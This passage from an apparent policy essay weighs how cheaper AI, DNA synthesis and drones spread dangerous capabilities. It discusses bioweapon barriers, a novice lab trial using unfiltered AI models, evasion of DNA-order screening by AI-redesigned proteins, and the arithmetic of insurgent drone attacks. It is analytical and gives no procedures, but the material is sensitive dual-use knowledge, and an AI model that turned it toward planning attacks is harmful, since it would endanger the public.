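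Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and some ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of September 2001, are patient. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but expects the risk to become serious when added up over millions of people and several years. The invented figures partly support him. If only one in a thousand of the would-be attackers had the patience to finish, the ten attacks a year would fall to one every hundred years, still a hundred times the experts' rate. But nobody has measured *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the larger assumption is that AI would enable 10 million unskilled people to attack.

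### Why well-funded programmes failed

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had both the skill and the wish to kill. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. It worked on biological weapons for years and tried to use them more than once in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died in those attempts. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin.

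Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that failures like this one are normal. She studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes and smaller ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Living material behaves unpredictably, so a procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another. When Soviet officials moved production of a weapon to a new plant, the staff there needed prolonged help from experienced colleagues in addition to written instructions.

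She finds that much of this tacit knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals. Programmes progress when specialists stay together for years and talk freely about what went wrong. Secrecy interferes with this because leaders who fear exposure separate their staff and tell each person only part of the plan. Politics can do as much damage, as when managers choose scientists for loyalty or demand results by an impossible date. An outside adviser can't easily repair an organisation whose members are afraid to report failure.

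On this evidence, the full cost of a biological weapon has been far higher than the price of equipment and materials, and it hasn't fallen nearly as fast. But the evidence comes from only a few programmes, most of which ended before DNA synthesis became cheap. The states among them usually wanted large, dependable stockpiles, and someone content with a single attack might need less. Aum Shinrikyo also made mistakes that a competent adviser could have pointed out. AI might therefore remove part of the obstacle, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

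### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous biological answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

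The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received no training beyond safety rules, so they had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to request. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial's main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed them, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the sequence.

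Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all participants. In the task with the clearest gap, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

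Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The model estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI on this estimate, with an interval from about 7 to about 26. AI may therefore have slightly reduced novices' chances of success, made no difference, or increased them substantially, though the model's estimated probability that AI helped was 86 per cent.

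The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the internet group's rate was much lower than 19 per cent. They calculate that, at that lower rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

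Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two sets of tests may not have measured the same thing.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills by watching someone else, but other results fit it less well. Over half of the internet group succeeded at a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor, and five novices finished the whole core sequence without AI. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to acquire than studies of weapons programmes suggest.

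Bad advice from the AI models caused some of the failures. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. This makes the result less reassuring about later models, since a model that made fewer mistakes could help novices more.

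Hong and colleagues say that their result isn't an estimate of the worst case. Users are gaining experience with AI, and some newer systems are designed for biology or connect to machines that do part of the work. Earlier in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep it running.

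The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be outside. Participants received a working laboratory and supplies, did the tasks separately, and had simplified versions of some of them. They didn't have to hide, and none was trying to hurt anyone. The finding that 5 or 6 per cent completed the core sequence therefore doesn't mean that the same share of the public could make a weapon.

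### Screening orders for DNA

Most people who want synthetic DNA still have to buy it from a company, so companies can limit who gets it by screening orders. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. DNA stays cheap for legitimate customers, so patients and researchers keep nearly all the benefits of lower prices.

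Companies began screening orders voluntarily. Private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 had shown the danger (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Many of the largest companies now screen, but screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut the others. Relying on goodwill has worked poorly. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study cited by Amodei, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that contained genetic material from a deadly virus.

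The US government first tried to encourage screening through its research funding. Its 2024 rules required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

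The new policy is stricter, according to an analysis by NTI, a Washington security organisation (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order above a minimum length with software that a federal agency has tested, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later president could change it.

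The rule also leaves out everyone who doesn't take federal money. As of November 2026, no US law requires a company to screen an order from a private laboratory or an individual. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the rule will protect against one mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers alike. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

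Congress could regulate the whole market. In January, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. The House also has a bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Binding rules have unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter in favour of them from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The signers include Altman and Amodei, who put very different weight on the dangers of cheap AI.

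Britain published guidance for suppliers in 2024 but did not require them to screen. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

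DNA is easy to send abroad, so one country's rules have limited effect. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. A country with a large market can still influence foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that they may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

The protection that screening gives depends on how many suppliers do it and how well. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the novice trial. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker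 who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen would succeed much more often, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information obscure.

A failure rate of 72 per cent would be far too low against many attackers, but a refused order can delay an attacker and, if the supplier reports it, alert the police that someone may be planning an attack. The police would get no such warning from a shop that sold a criminal a car. Screening therefore raises the risk of arrest and makes the material harder to get.

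The screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that, in computer tests, AI could redesign some proteins so that screening programs failed to recognise them. The developers had already released patches when the paper appeared, and nobody had shown that the redesigned proteins would work. Kurzweil expected defence to keep pace in this way, but that depends on people continuing to look for weaknesses and on every supplier installing the updates.

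### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A *benchtop synthesiser* is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees an order. Researchers like these machines because they save days of waiting. If they became cheap, accurate and common, screening by DNA companies would be less effective at controlling access to dangerous DNA, even if every company screened perfectly. Regulators can inspect every company that sells DNA, but would find it much harder to inspect every laboratory that owns a machine.

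The new US policy deals with this by allowing federally funded laboratories to buy only synthesisers that will not make a sequence until an approved screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline work. The requirement resembles the "broadcast architecture" that Kurzweil favoured for self-copying machines.

The rule applies only to new machines. In 王's report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer a trade-in but doesn't require it. She also warns that screening doesn't block every route to a dangerous pathogen, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help regardless of how an outbreak started.

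It is hard to predict how fast the bottleneck will weaken. Carlson found no new performance figures for commercial synthesisers since 2008, so even the past trend is unclear. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 targets, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time. They accept that advances in biology and AI may one day make screening less effective than they had hoped, and say they would then move their money to other defences.

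## Small drones

Small drones are the clearest case of a military capability that became cheap and reached groups that states were trying to destroy. Armed groups have been bombing people with them for about a decade, while nobody seems to have committed mass murder with DNA ordered from a company.

In 2011 the United States made its first drone strike in Africa, against leaders of the Somali group al-Shabaab. It used a Predator, a $20 million aircraft that only the most advanced armed forces could operate, according to *Украйна не е единствената бойна организация, която оформя автономна война*, Dnes.bg's summary of an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Two years later the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small flying camera with four rotors (a *quadcopter*), for $679. A Phantom can't cross a country or carry a missile. Finding and hitting a particular person or vehicle from above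 became cheap only at short range.

### Islamic State over Mosul

In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers died while examining a small drone in which Islamic State had hidden a bomb. Within months the group was using consumer quadcopters to drop explosives on troops trying to retake Mosul, in northern Iraq. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that bombing attacks by drone peaked in the spring of 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US special operations, recalled 12 drones being overhead at once. The troops could only fire at them with small arms, even though American jets controlled the sky above the drones.

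Military officials believed Islamic State's drone attacks killed a little more than a dozen people. Even if the group kept up the lower rate of 60 attacks a month for only three months, it made 180 attacks, so it killed perhaps one person for every ten or fifteen attacks. The officials may have missed some deaths, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with drone injuries. Residents were afraid to leave their homes without checking the sky.

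Sellers had little chance of stopping Islamic State from buying drones. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Screening works for DNA because some sequences are recognisably dangerous, but a seller can't distinguish a quadcopter meant for dropping bombs from one meant for filming weddings. The coalition also tried to make Mosul a no-fly zone for commercial drones. Islamic State reportedly got round this, though Rassler isn't sure how well its methods worked.

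Islamic State's drone campaign cost much more than the drones themselves. The group held cities with factories, ran a central weapons bureaucracy and made its pilots fill in a form for each flight. It lost Mosul in July 2017, and observers reported only seven sightings of its drones that September. Quadcopters were as easy to buy as before, so the loss of territory probably did more to end the campaign than any control on sales.

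### Ukraine and the Sahel

In Ukraine, both armies turned small drones into mass-produced munitions. The typical one is a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, whose pilot watches through its camera and flies it into the target. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year, three times as many as in 2024. The planned spending was about $2.6 billion, or less than $600 per drone. An Ethiopian factory that can produce thousands of FPV drones makes them for $5,000 to $10,000 each, according to Eurasia Review's *Ethiopia Strives For Aerial Dominance*. The designs may differ, but Wright's rule would also predict a much lower price in Ukraine, where total output is so much larger.

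The methods then spread to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch there, made fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). In June 2025 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, hit a convoy of Malian and Russian troops with drones controlled through optical fibre, which jammers can't block. Such drones had first appeared in Ukraine little more than a year earlier. ČT24's *Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti* reports that FPV attacks forced Russian paramilitaries to abandon their bases in the Malian city of Kidal in April 2026. Mali's fleet of Turkish drones couldn't prevent the withdrawal.

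Few of the obstacles to building a biological weapon slowed these groups down. Some fighters in Mali told reporters that Ukrainians had given them a one-month course in flying drones, which Ukraine denies. Whoever taught them, a month is far less than the years weapons biologists spend training. Nigeria strictly controls imports of civilian drones, but in January 2026 jihadists attacked an army base there with several armed drones. A researcher cited by La Nouvelle Tribune says such groups smuggle drones across the country's porous borders.

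The attacks are still fairly crude. In August 2026 UN sanctions monitors reported that none of the three main jihadist branches in the region had used fibre-optic drones or swarms, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). Deaths from air attacks of all kinds rose by 42 per cent in a year, to 5,980, but conventional air strikes caused about 80 per cent of them. Drones, including those flown by governments, therefore caused about 1,200.

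### What violent groups adopt

Islamic State's choice of weapon fits a pattern that the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin described in *Power to the People* (2019). She argues that violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and good enough for their purpose, and seldom use the most advanced weapons. Companies usually sell these technologies openly for peaceful use. Miners used dynamite before anarchists used it to attack kings. The AK-47 rifle was designed for soldiers, but it suited insurgents because it was light, reliable and simple, and it let small groups match government troops at close range.

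Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported dynamite-era bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to a review in War on the Rocks. This suggests that attacks were more common where explosives were easier to get. But factories, large cities and political unrest tend to occur in the same regions, so the distances can't separate the effect of supply from the effects of the other two.

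Aum Shinrikyo, which used biological and chemical weapons, is an exception that helps explain the pattern, because it killed fewer people than some terrorists have killed with a single truck bomb. If most groups choose weapons more sensibly, the cost of a fixed capability is a better guide to terrorism than the most advanced technology is. A $600 FPV drone matters more to these groups than a new American stealth drone. They can also adopt new technology quickly when it is cheap and simple, as the FLA did with fibre-optic drones that were barely a year old.

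### The price of shooting one down

In 2017 the American general David Perkins told a military conference that a close ally had used a Patriot missile to shoot down a quadcopter worth about $200. The press put the price of a Patriot at about $3 million, 15,000 times as much. Perkins said an enemy could respond by buying as many quadcopters as possible to use up the ally's missiles.

The ally may still have been right to fire. If the quadcopter had a 10 per cent chance of destroying a $100 million radar, ignoring it would have cost $10 million on average. More generally, a shot that is sure to hit is worth its price when

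*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the drone would destroy its target, *V* is the target's value and *C* is the cost of the shot. A Patriot would make no sense as protection for a $50,000 truck. Even when the sum favours firing, the missile might be needed later against something worse, because factories make only hundreds of Patriots a year.

Most defences cost far less than a Patriot. A jammer blocks the radio link between a drone and its pilot without using ammunition, so one device can stop many drones. Jamming doesn't work on fibre-optic drones, but nets can catch them, and some Ukrainian cities have hung nylon netting over roads and buildings, according to Truthdig's *As Militaries Expand Drone Usage, Populations Live in Terror*. Ukrainian companies also make interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. Crews fly them into Russian long-range attack drones that cost tens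 of thousands, so in those encounters the defender spends less than the attacker.

Budgets matter as well as prices. A government with a thousand times as much money as a rebel group can spend a hundred times as much on each encounter. But it also has to put defences wherever the group might attack, and on any given day most of them will be somewhere other than where the attack comes.

### When both sides spend more

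*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that one side can gain an advantage even when attacker and defender both double their spending. For example, a wall along half a country's border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

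Their model of a ground invasion shows how this happens, and it's easy to restate with drones. Suppose an attacker threatens ten power stations, and the defender has as many interceptor drones as the attacker has attack drones. The defender doesn't know which stations the attacker will choose, so it spreads its interceptors evenly. Each interceptor can destroy two attackers. At most 100 drones can attack one station without getting in each other's way, and the attacker sends 100 to as many stations as it can. If it attacks *k* stations, each side has 100*k* drones and each station has 10*k* interceptors, which destroy 20*k* attackers. For *k* up to 5, the number that get through is therefore

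*k* × (100 − 20*k*).

| Drones on each side | Stations attacked | Interceptors at each station | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

The attacker does well at first because it can concentrate its drones while the defender can't. Once every station has 50 interceptors, there is no weak point left to attack.

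Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to keep getting harder as both sides build more missiles and interceptors. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80 per cent of them hit, 20 missiles out of 100 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Firing more interceptors per missile would help, but they can't form a solid wall because they would interfere with one another. By contrast, drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defensive wall of drones is plausible, though far from certain.

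The number of targets matters as much as the number of drones. Protecting ten power stations in the example takes 500 interceptors, but protecting a thousand markets and schools to the same standard would take 50,000. A rich state may be able to protect its power stations from drones long before it can protect its streets. Mali is much further behind, with few defences and very long roads. ČT24 quotes Nate Allen of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies as saying that insurgents have a certain advantage for now. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026), he says African governments will need several layers of defence. The model is consistent with his view, but it can't predict whether those governments will ever spend enough to reverse the insurgents' advantage.

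### Why states survived

States have lost their near-monopoly on precision air strikes. Armed groups now use drones in 17 African countries, by ACLED's count, and no government has found a way to take them back. States have lost control over who has drones, but cheap drones alone haven't brought down a government. Syria comes closest to a counterexample, where rebels used drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. But much of his army had stopped fighting, and his Russian and Iranian allies were busy with other wars.

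The main reason is that each device does little harm. In Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness, a drone attack is very easy but kills few people. Eighty strikes in a year can make a road impassable or drive soldiers out of a base, while the same number of releases of a contagious pathogen could be a global disaster.

States also bought drones. An American-made fighter costs between $80 million and $300 million, while a Turkish drone that can stay up for more than 24 hours costs $2 million to $5 million, according to Digi24's *Atacurile fantomă și armatele invizibile ale războiului modern*. ACLED finds that 40 African states have acquired combat drones, including many that could never afford a modern air force. In 2021 Ethiopian drones helped turn back an army advancing on the capital, but analysts cited by Eurasia Review warn that drones are less effective against scattered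 rebels.

The survival of states has not kept their citizens safe. *The Vanishing Front Line* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026. The more powerful drones in that war came from foreign governments, not shops. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein says that Egypt and Turkey supplied the Sudanese army and that the United Arab Emirates supplied its opponents, which the Emirates deny. The drone users nobody restrained in Sudan were two armies backed by foreign governments, rather than the lone killers and terrorists that writers who worry about cheap weapons usually have in mind.

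Large autonomous swarms could make drones much more dangerous. An FPV drone usually needs its own pilot, so a group needs about a thousand trained people to attack with a thousand drones at once. Some drones in Ukraine already steer themselves for the last part of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target. If software could do all of the pilot's work, anyone could copy it for almost nothing, and the number of drones in an attack would depend on money and materials rather than on trained pilots.

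Killing very large numbers of people with small drones would still be difficult. If one person died for every ten drones, roughly the upper end of the estimate for Islamic State, killing 100,000 people would take a million drones. These would cost $580 million at $580 each, and the attacker would have to secretly store and arm them all. Unlike pathogens, drones don't copy themselves, so if their price halved, the same money would buy an attack only twice as large. A thousand drones would cost $580,000, which many armed groups could afford, and would kill about 100 people at the same rate. Better guidance could raise that number considerably, especially if the drones all attacked one crowded, undefended place.

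## AI models: how fast a given capability gets cheaper, and who gets it

Copying an AI model's file costs almost nothing, unlike building another drone, so the expensive part is making the original. Developers *train* a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4. Each use of a trained model takes more computation, which may cost a fraction of a cent for a short answer or thousands of dollars for a very hard problem.

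A company that trains its own model pays for the training and can decide what the model will refuse to do. Someone who uses an existing model pays only for the computation each task takes. Cheaper training therefore leads to more independent developers, while cheaper use lets each user do more. Both costs are falling, but at different rates, so it is hard to estimate one from the other.

### From money to performance

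Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split training into two steps. A developer spends a sum of money, *i*, on computation, and the price of hardware determines how many calculations, *b*, the money buys:

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*).

The developer's algorithms then turn those calculations into a level of performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*).

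Substituting the first equation into the second gives the performance that a sum of money can buy:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips improve and as researchers find methods that need fewer calculations. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations per second that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, the number of calculations needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. As a result, training a program to classify pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

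Either kind of improvement has two effects. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance, and the access effect is that any level of performance somebody has already reached takes a smaller budget. The two always occur together because they are the same improvement, measured in performance or in dollars.

To see how this affects different developers, suppose that performance rises by one point whenever a developer gets ten times as much out of its training budget, and that better chips and algorithms provide that tenfold gain every year. That rate is faster than most estimates, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. Each of three developers keeps its annual training budget fixed, and a dangerous capability appears at 10 points.

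| Year | Developer spending $1 billion | Developer spending $10 million | Developer spending $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

The largest developer gets the dangerous capability in year 1, the medium-sized company in year 3 and the person with $10,000 in year 6. By then the largest developer has 15 points, so its lead is the same size as at the start.

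That lead protects other people only if it helps defenders. Pilz et al. and Chan et al. are both more hopeful that it will help them in computer security than in biology.

The largest developers have increased their budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

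If the largest developer in the table quadrupled its budget every year, it would gain an extra 0.6 points a year on the others. It would reach the dangerous capability a few months sooner, but the person with $10,000 would still reach it in year 6. Higher spending by the largest developer therefore lengthens the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, but does not prevent the spread.

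Secrecy can slow the access effect, because smaller developers benefit from a better algorithm only if they know about it. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of its model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. Unpublished methods still spread when employees change jobs or other researchers discover them independently. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

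### When followers catch up

A leader can't stay ahead if there is nothing left to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a billion dollars on a better one would gain almost nothing. If the scale in the table stopped at 12 points, the largest developer would reach the limit in year 3, the medium-sized one in year 5 and the smallest in year 8, after which all three would have equally good models.

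Even then, the leader might keep most of its customers, for instance because it had built its model into an office program they already used. In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. These advantages matter for competition between companies, but they don't stop the smallest developer from getting a dangerous capability.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether AI has a ceiling often depends on the measure of performance. The paper compares a frontier developer, which spends more on computation every year, with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from better chips and algorithms. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

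Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 per cent, is meek, because both developers approach the limit. Most measures without a limit are mighty. The exceptions grow more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is the amount of computation. With logarithms to base 10, log(log *C*) rises only from 1 to 2 as *C* goes from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>100</sup>.

The gap between two models can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A cheap model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and a frontier model on 0.1 per cent. Later, both error rates fall by 90 per cent.

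| | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a 20-step task, now | 82% | 98% |
| Success at a 20-step task, later | 98% | 99.8% |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, now | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

The gap on the 20-step task shrinks from 16 percentage points to 2, but the gap between the longest tasks the models can manage grows from about 620 steps to more than 6,200. A programmer who checks the work after every 20 steps will soon find the cheap model good enough, while one who wants to hand over a whole project will keep paying for the best. Similarly, powerful computers still play chess better than phones, but a phone can beat the world champion.

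Some dangerous capabilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement matters little. Once a cheap model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a pathogen, a more expensive model that could do it more elegantly adds little danger. Other kinds of harm have no obvious limit, such as the number of computers an attacker can break into or how quickly the attacker adapts when defenders respond. In those cases, a frontier developer can keep a real advantage. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from the spread of a capability, since they may need different skills.

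Their result concerns the long run. On a meek measure, the gap usually widens before it shrinks, and the mathematics doesn't determine how many years this takes. Followers also need other developers to keep sharing improvements. If leading companies kept nearly all their discoveries secret, followers might take decades to catch up.

### Why estimates of the price disagree

Companies usually charge for using a model by the *token*, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling range from 7 per cent to a factor of 900 a year. They differ so much mainly because researchers have measured the prices of different things.

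The fastest estimated declines are in the price per token. Researchers at Epoch AI chose several levels of performance on standard tests, or *benchmarks*, and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes falls of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Depending on the level, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

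A fall in the price per token can overstate the savings because newer models often use many more tokens. Many of them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model writes five times as many tokens, the user saves half rather than nine-tenths.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of running the benchmark at a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

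Estimates of how fast costs fall are considerably uncertain. On difficult science questions, the estimated fall was 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it was 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For repairing real software there were only 13 data points, which were compatible with no fall in cost. The rate also depended on the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

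Some of the fall in prices comes from competition, which forces sellers to accept smaller profits. To estimate how much came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After subtracting the effect of cheaper chips, they attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. This figure is for using models, not training them.

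In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, with the cheapest combination of model, amount of reasoning and number of tokens. The estimate is above the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, even though it accounts for the extra tokens that newer models use. It covers a longer period, which may explain part of the difference.

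*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimates, using an index like those statistical agencies use to measure inflation. Adjusted for the rising quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent), or by a factor of 1.7 a year. An index that only followed the price of each existing model would show a fall of just 7 per cent.

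Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Capability gets cheaper mostly when somebody launches a better model at about the price of the old ones, so its price falls in jumps. Half the total fall in Zhu's main index came in February 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 entered the data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. The index showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

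Zhu's rate is so much lower than Epoch AI's partly because it averages over the whole market, including many models that a thrifty buyer would never choose. That can't be the only reason, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. Both levels were modest by 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that modest capabilities were getting cheaper more slowly than advanced ones.

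All these estimates depend on benchmarks, which may overstate the capability of newer models. A model can score well because its training data included the test questions, which makes capability seem to get cheaper faster than it does. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks used to keep the capability scale consistent. Leaving out those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 40 to 29 per cent by Zhu's main method and from 59 to 32 per cent by another.

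Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew the first result in November 2026. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single round of measurements that summer, and the data couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold a year, so they can't confirm or refute that figure.

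An attacker can choose the cheapest model that will do the job, so the lowest price matters more than the average for the argument about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a task takes $1,000 of computation today. If the cost fell by 40 per cent a year, the rate Zhu found for the whole market, the task would cost $216 after three years. If the cost fell fivefold a year, it would be $8, and at 13-fold it would be less than 50 cents. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost of computation would soon matter little to someone who also had to pay for a laboratory.

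### Using the best model gets more expensive

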